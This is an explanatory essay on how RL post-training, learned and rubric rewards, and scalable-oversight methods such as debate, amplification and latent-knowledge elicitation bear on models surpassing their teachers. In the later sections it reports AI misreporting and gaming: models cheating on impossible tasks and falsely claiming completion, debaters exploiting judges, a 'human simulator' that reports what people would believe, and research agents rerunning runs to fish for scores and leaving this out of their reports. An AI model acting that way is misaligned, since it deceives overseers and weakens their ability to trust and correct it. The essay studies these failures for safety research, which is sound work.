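A model that fails a problem 256 times might still solve it on the thousandth try. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) therefore built a small artificial setting in which they knew everything the model had seen. They pretrained a network on rules for replacing short strings of letters, one rule at a time. The test was to reduce a long string to a single letter, and the harder strings needed more steps than the length limit allowed.

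Even with 1,024 attempts, the pretrained network solved only 17.5% of 80 problems and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had developed shortcuts that combined steps. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. The pretraining data contained no such combined steps, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

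The same study compared RL with imitation of the network's own successes. Imitation improved faster at first, then levelled off. A successful attempt may include an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies that step too. RL also trains on failed attempts at the same problem, so a step that is more common in failures becomes less likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained an ordinary language model to simplify logic circuits, but the shortcuts emerged only if pretraining had supplied suitable parts to combine.

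Later studies suggest that many of the changes RLVR ordinarily makes are quite limited. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an original model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' favourite next tokens differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the improvement from RL. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35%. The original model with substitutions also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so most of the gain in reliability doesn't require the trained model's loss of variety. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly finds that RLVR changed which outputs a model favoured but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors.

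However, changing a few tokens can redirect a whole solution. The combined solutions were almost twice as long as the original model's, and using the original model's most probable tokens at the same points recovered much less of the gain.

On balance, the evidence suggests that standard RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable, but that it can also build new procedures when the model already has the component skills and the training includes problems at the edge of its ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that the limit depends on the original model, the task and the length of training. For judgment, reliability may matter more than new procedures, because no program can pick the one sound analysis out of 256 drafts.

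### A proof that nobody had demonstrated

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. No expert could have demonstrated the proof to Claude, because no one had proved the conjecture before.

The sources cover the checking in the most detail. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had checked it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors. People can therefore rely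 on the result without trusting Claude or understanding the argument.

Human guidance and existing mathematics also contributed to the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, and a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the field's work from the past 50 years. People produced that work, though Claude may have learned it in pretraining or found it later. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, used no human games. Anthropic had also described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a lesser result.

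The contribution of search is harder to isolate because these accounts don't include how many approaches Claude tried, how often Lean's feedback redirected it, or how much of its skill came from RL. So the proof can't settle the dispute over RLVR. But it does show that a model trained largely on human work can help produce something no human had done, when an expert guides it and a machine can check the result.

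### A goal inferred from better and worse attempts

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as fundamentally limited to tasks with a checker, such as mathematics and competitive programming. Where no checker exists, developers can try to infer from the expert's behaviour what the expert was aiming for. This method, called inverse reinforcement learning, produces a reward function that RL can then maximise.

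Many inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations appear nearly perfect, which ties the learner to the demonstrator's level. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which looks instead for a reward that explains why some attempts are better than others. It needs only a set of attempts ranked from worst to best.

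A network assigns a reward to each situation, and adding these up gives a total $R$ for each attempt. The network's predicted probability that attempt $j$ ranks above attempt $i$ is

$$P(i \prec j) = \frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

Training adjusts the rewards to make the actual rankings likely. If two attempts have total rewards of 3 and 1, the first has a predicted 88% chance of ranking higher. RL then trains a player to maximise the learned reward. If attempts that get further along a road rank higher, for example, the reward may keep rising past the furthest point any of them reached.

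Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games. For each game, they took 12 attempts by a partly trained program and ranked them by the true score, but hid the score from the learner.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
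| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, while imitation never matched even the average one. But in Hero, the learned reward led to no points, and in Pong, it favoured long games without a clear winner. The huge score in Q*bert was lucky, since the learned reward tracked the true score poorly there and the points came from a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge.

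T-REX tolerates some ranking errors. In a simulated hopping task, it still worked with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Crowd workers who ranked the Atari attempts got between 63% and 88% of pairs right, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games. When trained on attempts by human novices, ranked by true score, it beat the best novice in three of five games.

Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose a statistician ranks two drafts about the tutoring programme. One deserves 6 points out of 10 and the other deserves 5, but she gives the second 2 extra points for its very cautious wording, so she always ranks it first. A reward that explains her rankings will give caution the same extra weight. RL may then push caution further than she ever would, until the model's reports contain no conclusions.

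An expert who ranks cautious drafts higher may overrate caution, or she may be right to value it because she knows her clients overreact to bold claims. She would rank the drafts the same way in both cases, so collecting more rankings can't show which is true. That requires other evidence, such as her own explanation or a record of what clients did with past reports.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric requires experts to state what they value instead of leaving a network to infer it. To turn a rubric into a reward, a grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets. One simple formula is

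$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The tutoring rubric from earlier gives 5 points for comparing pupils with similar earlier scores and 2 for a margin of error, and takes off 4 for an unsupported claim about cause. An analysis that meets both positive criteria and avoids the unsupported claim gets 1. One that reports a margin of error but compares the wrong pupils and claims that tutoring caused the gap gets $(2-4)/7$, or about −0.29. RL can then use these rewards just as it uses a checker's.

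*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) labels each criterion in a rubric as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). A language model writes the criteria from a reference answer, so a demonstration can become a rubric. On HealthBench's healthcare questions, training with the best version of this method scored up to about 30% higher than training on a single overall rating. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining checkable rewards for some questions with rubric rewards for others worked better than using either alone.

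A rubric doesn't raise the ceiling if it only measures agreement with an expert. In *R³* (2026), Wu, Qu and colleagues trained a model to give instructions to a simulated robot. For one task, the model first imitated an expert's written reasoning, then trained with RL. A rubric-guided judge rewarded instructions that meant the same as the expert's, and reasoning that justified them. This worked better than imitating the instructions alone, and the method also worked on a second task without the written reasoning. But an instruction better than the expert's would still lose points if it meant something different.

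A rubric that describes good work can take a model further, because people can often recognise better work than they can produce. Suppose a model's analyses are sound 40% of the time and the statisticians' own are sound 70% of the time. If the statisticians' criteria classify 90% of both sound and flawed analyses correctly, the share of approved analyses that are sound is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1} = 86\%$$

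So a model that learned to write only analyses like the approved ones could do better than the statisticians. Its ceiling would be what they can recognise and write down, rather than what they can do themselves. They will fail to write down some of what they recognise, as lawyers did when their choices between answers proved a better guide to quality than their rubric scores.

The 86% can also fall as training continues. If all the flawed analyses that pass share one flaw, training rewards that flaw as if it were good work, and the model may learn to produce it more often if it is easier to produce. For example, a district's only test scores may date from halfway through the programme. A sound analysis leaves these scores out, reports a margin of error and gets 2 points out of 7. An analysis that adjusts for them may get all 7, because a careless grader could count them as "earlier scores",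 and RL would then teach the mistake that the statisticians wanted to prevent.

Developers may not notice that accuracy is falling, because the reward still rises. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that the more a reward depends on the model it trains, the more the measured gains depend on weaknesses in the evaluator.

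The statisticians could read the highest-scoring analyses after each round of training and add a pitfall for every flaw they find. This would catch the mistake with the halfway scores, but not a flaw that none of them recognises.

### What demonstrations still contribute

A model learns nothing from RL on a problem when every attempt fails. SFT on demonstrations can produce the first successes for RL to reward.

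In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations only on problems where RL had few or no correct attempts to learn from. In each of three rounds, they had the model attempt every problem 256 times, chose 20 that it rarely or never solved, and trained it on a teacher model's solutions to those before continuing with RL. Averaged across five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. These few demonstrations apparently supplied approaches that RL could not find alone.

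Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, asked how a much larger supply of demonstrations affects the final ceiling. They split it into two parts:

$$A_{\text{post}} = P_{\text{sft}} + PL_{\text{rl}}$$

$P_{\text{sft}}$ is the model's score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and $PL_{\text{rl}}$ is the most that reinforcement learning (RL) could still add. The estimate of the ceiling $A_{\text{post}}$ comes from fitting a curve to the scores during RL and extending it to unlimited computation. More SFT can raise $P_{\text{sft}}$ but shrink $PL_{\text{rl}}$, so the best score after SFT doesn't guarantee the best final score.

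Their first comparison used Qwen2.5-7B and the average score on a set of mathematics tests.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| RL alone, estimated ceiling | 74.3 |
| SFT alone | 76.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 78.1 |

RL alone improved faster at first but soon levelled off. Methods that mixed imitation and RL in the same step also fell short of SFT followed by RL, and some were unstable. With a weaker starting model, Llama3.2-3B, RL alone raised the score only from 2.1 to 3.0. SFT raised it to 67.7, and SFT followed by RL raised it to as much as 70.4.

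Ding and colleagues then varied when RL began, using a stronger version of RL. With 889,000 demonstrations, switching early gave Qwen an estimated ceiling of 80.7, while waiting until the loss on held-back demonstrations stopped falling gave 84.0. SFT accounted for 77.3 of that, leaving 6.7 points for RL to add. When SFT ran far too long on a smaller set of easy problems, the model overfitted badly and lost much of its ability to improve through RL. The lowest loss on held-back demonstrations predicted the final ceiling well (a correlation of −0.92), so a developer could use it to compare datasets before paying for RL.

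The number of demonstrations mattered most, and harder problems helped when the number was fixed. Results from a small dataset depended on the model. With 1,000 demonstrations, SFT brought Qwen to 74.1, close to the 77.3 it reached with 889,000. Llama reached only 24.2, and RL added less than a point. This is another reason for a firm with 1,000 repairs to start with a model that is already good at statistics.

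But the "expert" in this study was DeepSeek-R1, a model that had itself learned to reason through RL, so SFT on its demonstrations passed on some of the benefit of that earlier RL. Solutions written by people may work differently, and in Ren and colleagues' experiment, short human-written solutions lowered scores. The statisticians' repairs are human demonstrations of a task without a checker, and Ding and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to human demonstrations or to such tasks.

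## How can people supervise judgment that is better than their own?

When no program can check the work, the reward in RL comes from people, or from rubrics and models that stand in for them. Such a reward can make a model better than its teachers only if people can recognise better work than they can produce. Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let people supervise work they could not reliably do or check unaided. Researchers in the field mostly assume that people can recognise better work than they can produce, and look for ways to extend that ability.

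### When judging is easier than doing

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. This can also be true when there is no mechanical check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which people do well even though they would struggle to write down the rule. The paper calls tasks without clear criteria "fuzzy".

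On other fuzzy tasks, people's judgment is systematically wrong. For example, most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Similarly, a business owner may read a contract, find nothing wrong and sign it, because only a lawyer would notice that a clause is missing.

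A small loss of accuracy in the judge can undo the advantage. In the rubric example, 40% of a model's analyses were sound, the statisticians' criteria classified 90% of analyses correctly, and 86% of the approved analyses were sound. Suppose the analyses get more elaborate, and the criteria now classify only 60% correctly. The share of approved analyses that are sound falls to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = 50\%$$

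and training on those approvals would reward a flawed analysis as often as a sound one.

### Splitting a question into parts

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. Their idea was that a person who can't answer a hard question may still be able to split it into easier ones and combine the answers. The method works as follows:

1. Train a model to answer simple questions as a person would.
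2. Give the person a harder question. She splits it up, has copies of the model answer the parts, and puts the answers together.
3. Train the model to give her combined answer directly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the improved model and harder questions.

Step 3 is ordinary imitation, but the demonstrator is a person with a team of assistants that improve every round. The ceiling therefore rises with the model, much as it did when AlphaGo Zero imitated its own search.

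In the tutoring case, an official with no training in statistics could ask whether pupils chose to join, how they had scored before, and how large the gap is between tutored and untutored pupils with similar earlier scores. She could probably combine the three answers correctly. But she would first have to think of asking whether pupils chose to join, and the statistician supplied that insight.

Mistakes can also build up. If every question splits into three and the splitting goes four levels deep, the final answer depends on 81 simple answers. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only 44% of the time ($0.99^{81}$).

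The first experiments used small computing problems that split neatly into parts, such as finding the shortest path through a network, but tasks that require judgment may not split so neatly. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, however finely someone divided the task. Bowkis and colleagues accept that some parts will still require judgment. They think splitting helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established how often the parts are easier.

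Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about combining the answers, because the answers may share an error. If ten studies that favour tutoring all assume that earlier scores capture how motivated a pupil was, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, then there is at least a 10% chance that all ten are wrong. A person could judge every study correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues argue that neither amplification nor debate has a good way to deal with such shared uncertainty.

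### Debate and critiques

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, also in 2018. Two copies of a model take turns arguing for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Training rewards the winner. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make arguing for the truth the best way to win.

One copy might claim that the tutoring worked, citing the fact that pupils who joined scored eight points higher. The other replies that those pupils were already ahead. The first says their earlier lead was small, and the second points to a column in the data. The judge only has to look at that column.

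Debate reduces how much a judge has to check. If every claim in an argument rests on ten others, and the argument is five levels deep, there are 100,000 claims at the bottom. A judge can't check them all, but a debater who knows which one is weak can lead her to it in five steps. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a proof by Irving and colleagues that, in an idealised debate where both sides play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE. That class contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, including many that would take impossibly long.

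A critique is a simpler form of help, in which a model lists the flaws in a piece of work and a person decides whether they are real. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues had models criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. But a model rewarded for every flaw the person accepts may learn to invent flaws. It might persuade a reader that the district with the tutoring lottery had misread its result, even though the result was sound. In a debate, the other side can dispute a false criticism like this.

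Developers can use either method to produce rewards as well as to help a reader. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a version in which a weak judge sees the problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument. The judge's verdict is the training signal.

### Testing the methods on people who know less

If a task is beyond everyone, nobody can tell whether a method of supervising it worked. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this, called sandwiching. It uses a task for which a model has more relevant knowledge than a group of non-experts, and experts can grade the results. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model, using any help the method allows, but can't consult the experts. The experts then grade the answers.

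As with the PGR, we can measure how much of the gap between non-experts and experts the method closes. If it helps people who know less than today's experts, that is some reason to expect it to help the experts when models know more than the experts do. In an early trial by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who questioned an unreliable chatbot did better on hard exam questions than the chatbot alone or people without it.

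The firm could run such a test by asking district officials to accept or reject a set of tutoring analyses. Only some officials would read a debate about each analysis first. The firm would take the right answers from the districts that ran lotteries, which is safer than relying on the statisticians.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 507 people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported early research. Participants chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison condition called consultancy,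 other people questioned a single adviser who argued for one statement, whether or not it was true.

| Method | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

Debate helped and consultancy didn't. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related subjects, but a p-value of 1.0 gives no support for that. The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the method had no effect.

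The starting figure for debate was low because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Guessing would have scored 50%. The percentages for debate fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges, which gives the final score a margin of error of about ten points. So the experiment is decent evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't show that the judges ended up much better than guessing, and they did worse than the weighted vote.

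Model judges did not benefit from debate in the same way. In one setting GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't reliably help either. A developer who replaces the human judge with a small model to save money may therefore lose any benefit debate was providing.

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether debate works. Carro and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone, and in a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A hidden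 text also makes the judge's work easier if the debaters can quote it, but two models arguing about which pupils to compare may have no passage to quote.

The skill gap between the judge and the debaters also matters. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how often a weaker system could supervise a stronger one in four games, including debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, for a given skill gap, supervision succeeded most often in debate, but success fell in every game as the supervised system got stronger.

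### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate depends on an honest debater being able to point out the flaw in a false argument. Sometimes a false argument has so many steps that nobody can find the flaw, including the debater who made it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose an analysis reaches a false conclusion through 100 calculations, and each one looks right. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps from the results of a lottery in a neighbouring district, so she knows that at least one calculation is wrong. When she says so, her opponent asks which one. If she can't tell, she can guess, but she will probably be wrong and look foolish. Otherwise, the judge has only her vague complaint to weigh against 100 plausible steps.

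In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply. The prover breaks the argument into steps, and the estimator gives each step a probability of being right, without having to find the bad one. The prover then has to choose a step and show that the estimate for it is wrong. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 calculations a 99% chance of being right. If the calculations are independent, the whole argument then has a 37% chance of being right ($0.99^{100}$). The prover can't easily attack any single estimate, because it doesn't know which step is wrong either.

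The honest side can then win without doing much more work than its opponent. However, the proof requires the conclusion to be stable, meaning that tiny changes in the estimates must not change it much. The 100 calculations come close to breaking that condition, since raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% would raise the chance that the whole argument is correct from 37% to 90%. It isn't clear how often real arguments about judgment are stable enough.

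### Judges who can be swayed

Another worry is that the more persuasive side will win even when it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that researchers in scalable oversight have rarely studied people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. A debater that learned a judge's politics could argue for whichever answer fits those politics.

Training makes this worse, because it rewards whatever wins. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which debate training with a weaker model as judge made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in research, if people catch and penalise most kinds of error, the errors that survive training are those people don't notice, so a report that looks free of errors becomes weaker evidence as training goes on. Current models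 already misreport their work when a task is hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of attempts.

Some evidence supports debate. Persuasion affects every method that relies on human approval, so debate should be judged by whether it is less vulnerable than the alternatives. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, hearing two opposing persuasive advisers improved people's answers, but hearing only one did not. A 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues found the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) than standard training with AI feedback.

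Another suggestion is to use a jury, since a trick that works on one judge may fail on another. Carro and colleagues found that whether this helps depends on who the jurors are. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, even when the minority with the right answer had been more confident. In diverse panels the pattern reversed. Independent votes from people with different backgrounds therefore look safer than a discussion among people who think alike.

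### A model that reports what people would believe

A judge can teach the wrong lesson even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera and train the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where they are confident of the answer.

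Two different ways of answering would fit those cases. The AI could report what it has itself worked out about the diamond, or it could predict what a person would conclude from the camera. The report calls the second method the human simulator. The two methods agree whenever people are right, but they differ when a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. Even if the AI has detected the photograph, the human simulator still answers that the diamond is there, because a person would think so.

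Mistakes in the training labels make training more likely to produce the simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 50 wrong, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while an honest reporter matches only 950 and so scores worse. In the tutoring case, a simulator would give the statisticians the conclusions they would have reached themselves, even on analyses where it had detected something they missed.

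One proposed remedy is to penalise complicated ways of answering, on the theory that simulating a person takes more work than reporting a fact. The report cautions that this penalty could instead favour simulation. If a model thinks in concepts very unlike ours, translating them might be harder than predicting what we would say. In the weak-to-strong experiments, large student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. This is only slightly reassuring, because Burns and colleagues warned that human mistakes may be easier to imitate than those teachers' mistakes were.

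Debate and critiques may help, since an opponent has a reason to mention the photograph. They work only if the opponent is rewarded for telling the judge something she didn't know, and if she can confirm it.

### Can confused experts train good researchers?

These problems arise together in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. AI companies plan to have AI do much of this research, but the experts who would train it disagree about what good alignment research looks like, and nobody has yet solved the problem it would be trained to solve.

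Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, summarises a concern of the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth as "garbage-in, garbage-out". They worry that if people train a model to do research they don't understand, the model will repeat their confusion in a convincing form. People would only have to grade the research, not write it, but this advantage may be small. Clymer's example is a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how fast AI would overtake people. Both made reasonable points, and onlookers couldn't tell who was right.

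Clymer replies that developers could train how a model revises its beliefs rather than what it concludes. Graders would score how an agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Suppose an agent thinks tutoring has a 50% chance of working, then finds a result that is four times as likely if tutoring works as if it doesn't. The agent should raise its estimate to 80%. A grader can check that without knowing whether tutoring works. But the grader has to agree that the result is four times as likely, which can take as much judgment as the original question.

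Clymer would choose questions that graders have no strong views about, so that they don't reward answers for agreeing with their own opinions. For example, he suggests asking how student loan policy will affect university enrolment instead of whether guns should be legal. Developers would also train several agents under slightly different conditions and consult them as a group.

Clymer suggests that, as a minimum, developers could train agents to imitate the most reasonable thinkers of every political persuasion by predicting what they would do, then let the agents research and debate for a long time. He argues that if the imitation is faithful, trusting the agents is at least as good as trusting the people. Byrnes's argument about continual learning challenges this, because an agent that copies how someone thinks today may not be able to copy what years of research would teach them.

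Clymer accepts that the plan needs testing. He proposes training an agent on no data from after 2020, then checking whether the agent makes better forecasts than people and finds the main discoveries of the following years.

### Objections to the plan

Readers replied that reasoning can look careful without being careful. An agent rewarded for appearing to weigh evidence will produce text that appears to weigh it, and ranking such text by quality takes time and expertise. One commenter said that when he used language models for mathematics or unusual algorithms, their output looked right so often that finding the mistakes took him longer than doing the work himself. Clymer answered that an agent trained to look for subtle problems would find at least those that people can find. That seems right, but it doesn't help with problems that people can't find.

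Another objection was that the test by date requires agents to be unable to tell whether they are doing original research or work that people already know how to mark. Otherwise, they might behave well only when someone can check. Hiding this from them could mean withholding so much knowledge that they would no longer be useful.

The test also covers only discoveries that people went on to recognise, so it can't measure whether an agent can recognise a discovery that we would wrongly reject. And it should count mistakes. An agent that finds eight of the ten main discoveries but also confidently proposes 200 false ones hasn't shown good judgment, because in real use nobody would know which eight to believe.

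The deepest disagreement was about what agents would want. Clymer's plan works only if the agents start out mostly trying to do their job and keep doing so as their research becomes too complex for people to follow. He suggested that they could monitor one another and correct any drift, much as human institutions do. A critic answered that most groups of people who work on a hard problem for long enough end up doing something else, and that we have far less experience of how an AI's goals might change. Clymer pointed out that Claude seems to care about the law more than most people do. The critic had seen the same behaviour but thought it showed how the model acts now, not whether its goals would last.

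In a further exchange, one commenter distinguished relying completely on AI researchers from merely working faster with them. He guessed that AI able to do week-long programming experiments could speed up safety work five to ten times without having any interesting ideas of its own. His critic doubted that such experiments make up enough of the work. There is some reason for doubt, because even if AI did its share of a project instantly, it would have to do 80% of the work for a fivefold speedup and 90% for a tenfold one, assuming people did the rest at their usual pace.

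### Research that can be tested and research that can't

Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Wentworth about part of this work, because he separates kinds of research by how people evaluate them. People judge some research by whether a single number improves, such as a model's error at predicting text. In ordinary experimental science, researchers also have to ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their predictions. He thinks people have a good record of judging such work.

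Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, is different because people get no result that shows whether they were right, and they disagree about the same questions for generations. Some alignment research is like this, including attempts to work out what an AI's goals are or whether a collection of evidence shows that it is safe to use. Carlsmith therefore suggests automating experimental research first. AI could run many experiments on debate, how training generalises and what happens inside models, and the results might give people better tools for judging the conceptual work.

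Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. If a firm trained a model on enough of one excellent statistician's analyses, and had good evidence that the model behaved as she would on new cases, the firm might trust the model's answers where it couldn't check them. Carlsmith regards this as an open possibility, but notes that alignment is a young field with few examples and few experts to learn from.

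Some readers thought Carlsmith drew too sharp a line between the two kinds of research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that experiments depend on concepts, and that some of the researchers he had in mind were probably not measuring what they thought they were. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously. Nobody can safely release a powerful AI to see whether it does harm, so researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty. It is a fuzzy question how much we can infer from a good score on a substitute about whether the AI would do harm. In most sciences, later work would expose a wrong answer, but here people might act on it before that happens.

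### Two trials of AI researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents had beaten experienced people at a form of alignment research. The study came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, as did the earlier study in which agents improved weak-to-strong training. Two months later, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, answered "not yet".

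| | Chen and colleagues | Owen and Bye |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce ten known faults, such as deception, in small models | Invent a new method of training models |
| Human standard | Ideas that researchers had up to eight hours to develop | A recently published method |
| Agents' resources | About 150 scored methods per fault, each with 30 minutes of training | 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors for each model |
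| Result | Agents ahead on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas | At best 15% of the human method's gain |

Chen and colleagues had five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on each fault in parallel. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, much like the PGR. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests per fault with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another scores 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%.

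Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten faults. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods trained a model on a selection of its own outputs. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. The 28 researchers each submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs for up to two days. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), calls the human ideas "one-shot" and drops "reliably" from the title. The improvements also made all ten models worse at following instructions,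 five of them by about 10 to 12 points, and the safeguard against lost ability was too coarse to reject them.

Owen and Bye set a higher standard by asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to match a human-designed training method published too recently for either model to have seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after allowing for how much Sol's method slowed down training. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods it had already seen. Fable 5 found no improvement.

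This is close to the date-based test that Clymer had proposed, but such a test quickly becomes invalid. By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had probably been trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, without citing the source of the idea. It still fell short, so the difficulty was in carrying out an idea as well as having one.

Both tasks had a number to improve, so Carlsmith's distinction can't explain why the two studies came out differently. The standard the agents had to beat and the feedback they received are more likely reasons. Chen and colleagues' agents had to beat a first draft. They had well-known faults to fix, many published remedies to draw on, and a new score after every half hour of training. Owen and Bye's agents had to beat finished work that had succeeded well enough to be worth copying. Owen and Bye also tried only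 one human method, and another might have been easier to beat. Neither study tested conceptual research.

Agents in both studies reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those involved such reruns. Both of Owen and Bye's original models, Fable 5 and Sol, did this too. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its final report, and Sol left them out of its own. Both reports also made old ideas sound new.

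Owen and Bye could tell that this research had not succeeded because they had the records of every run and a human result to compare with. Anyone who read only the reports would have thought it had succeeded. For open-ended questions, the best available check may be review by an expert who has already done the work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two such checks, in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors graded the result. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but on this early evidence they can't yet do open-ended research.
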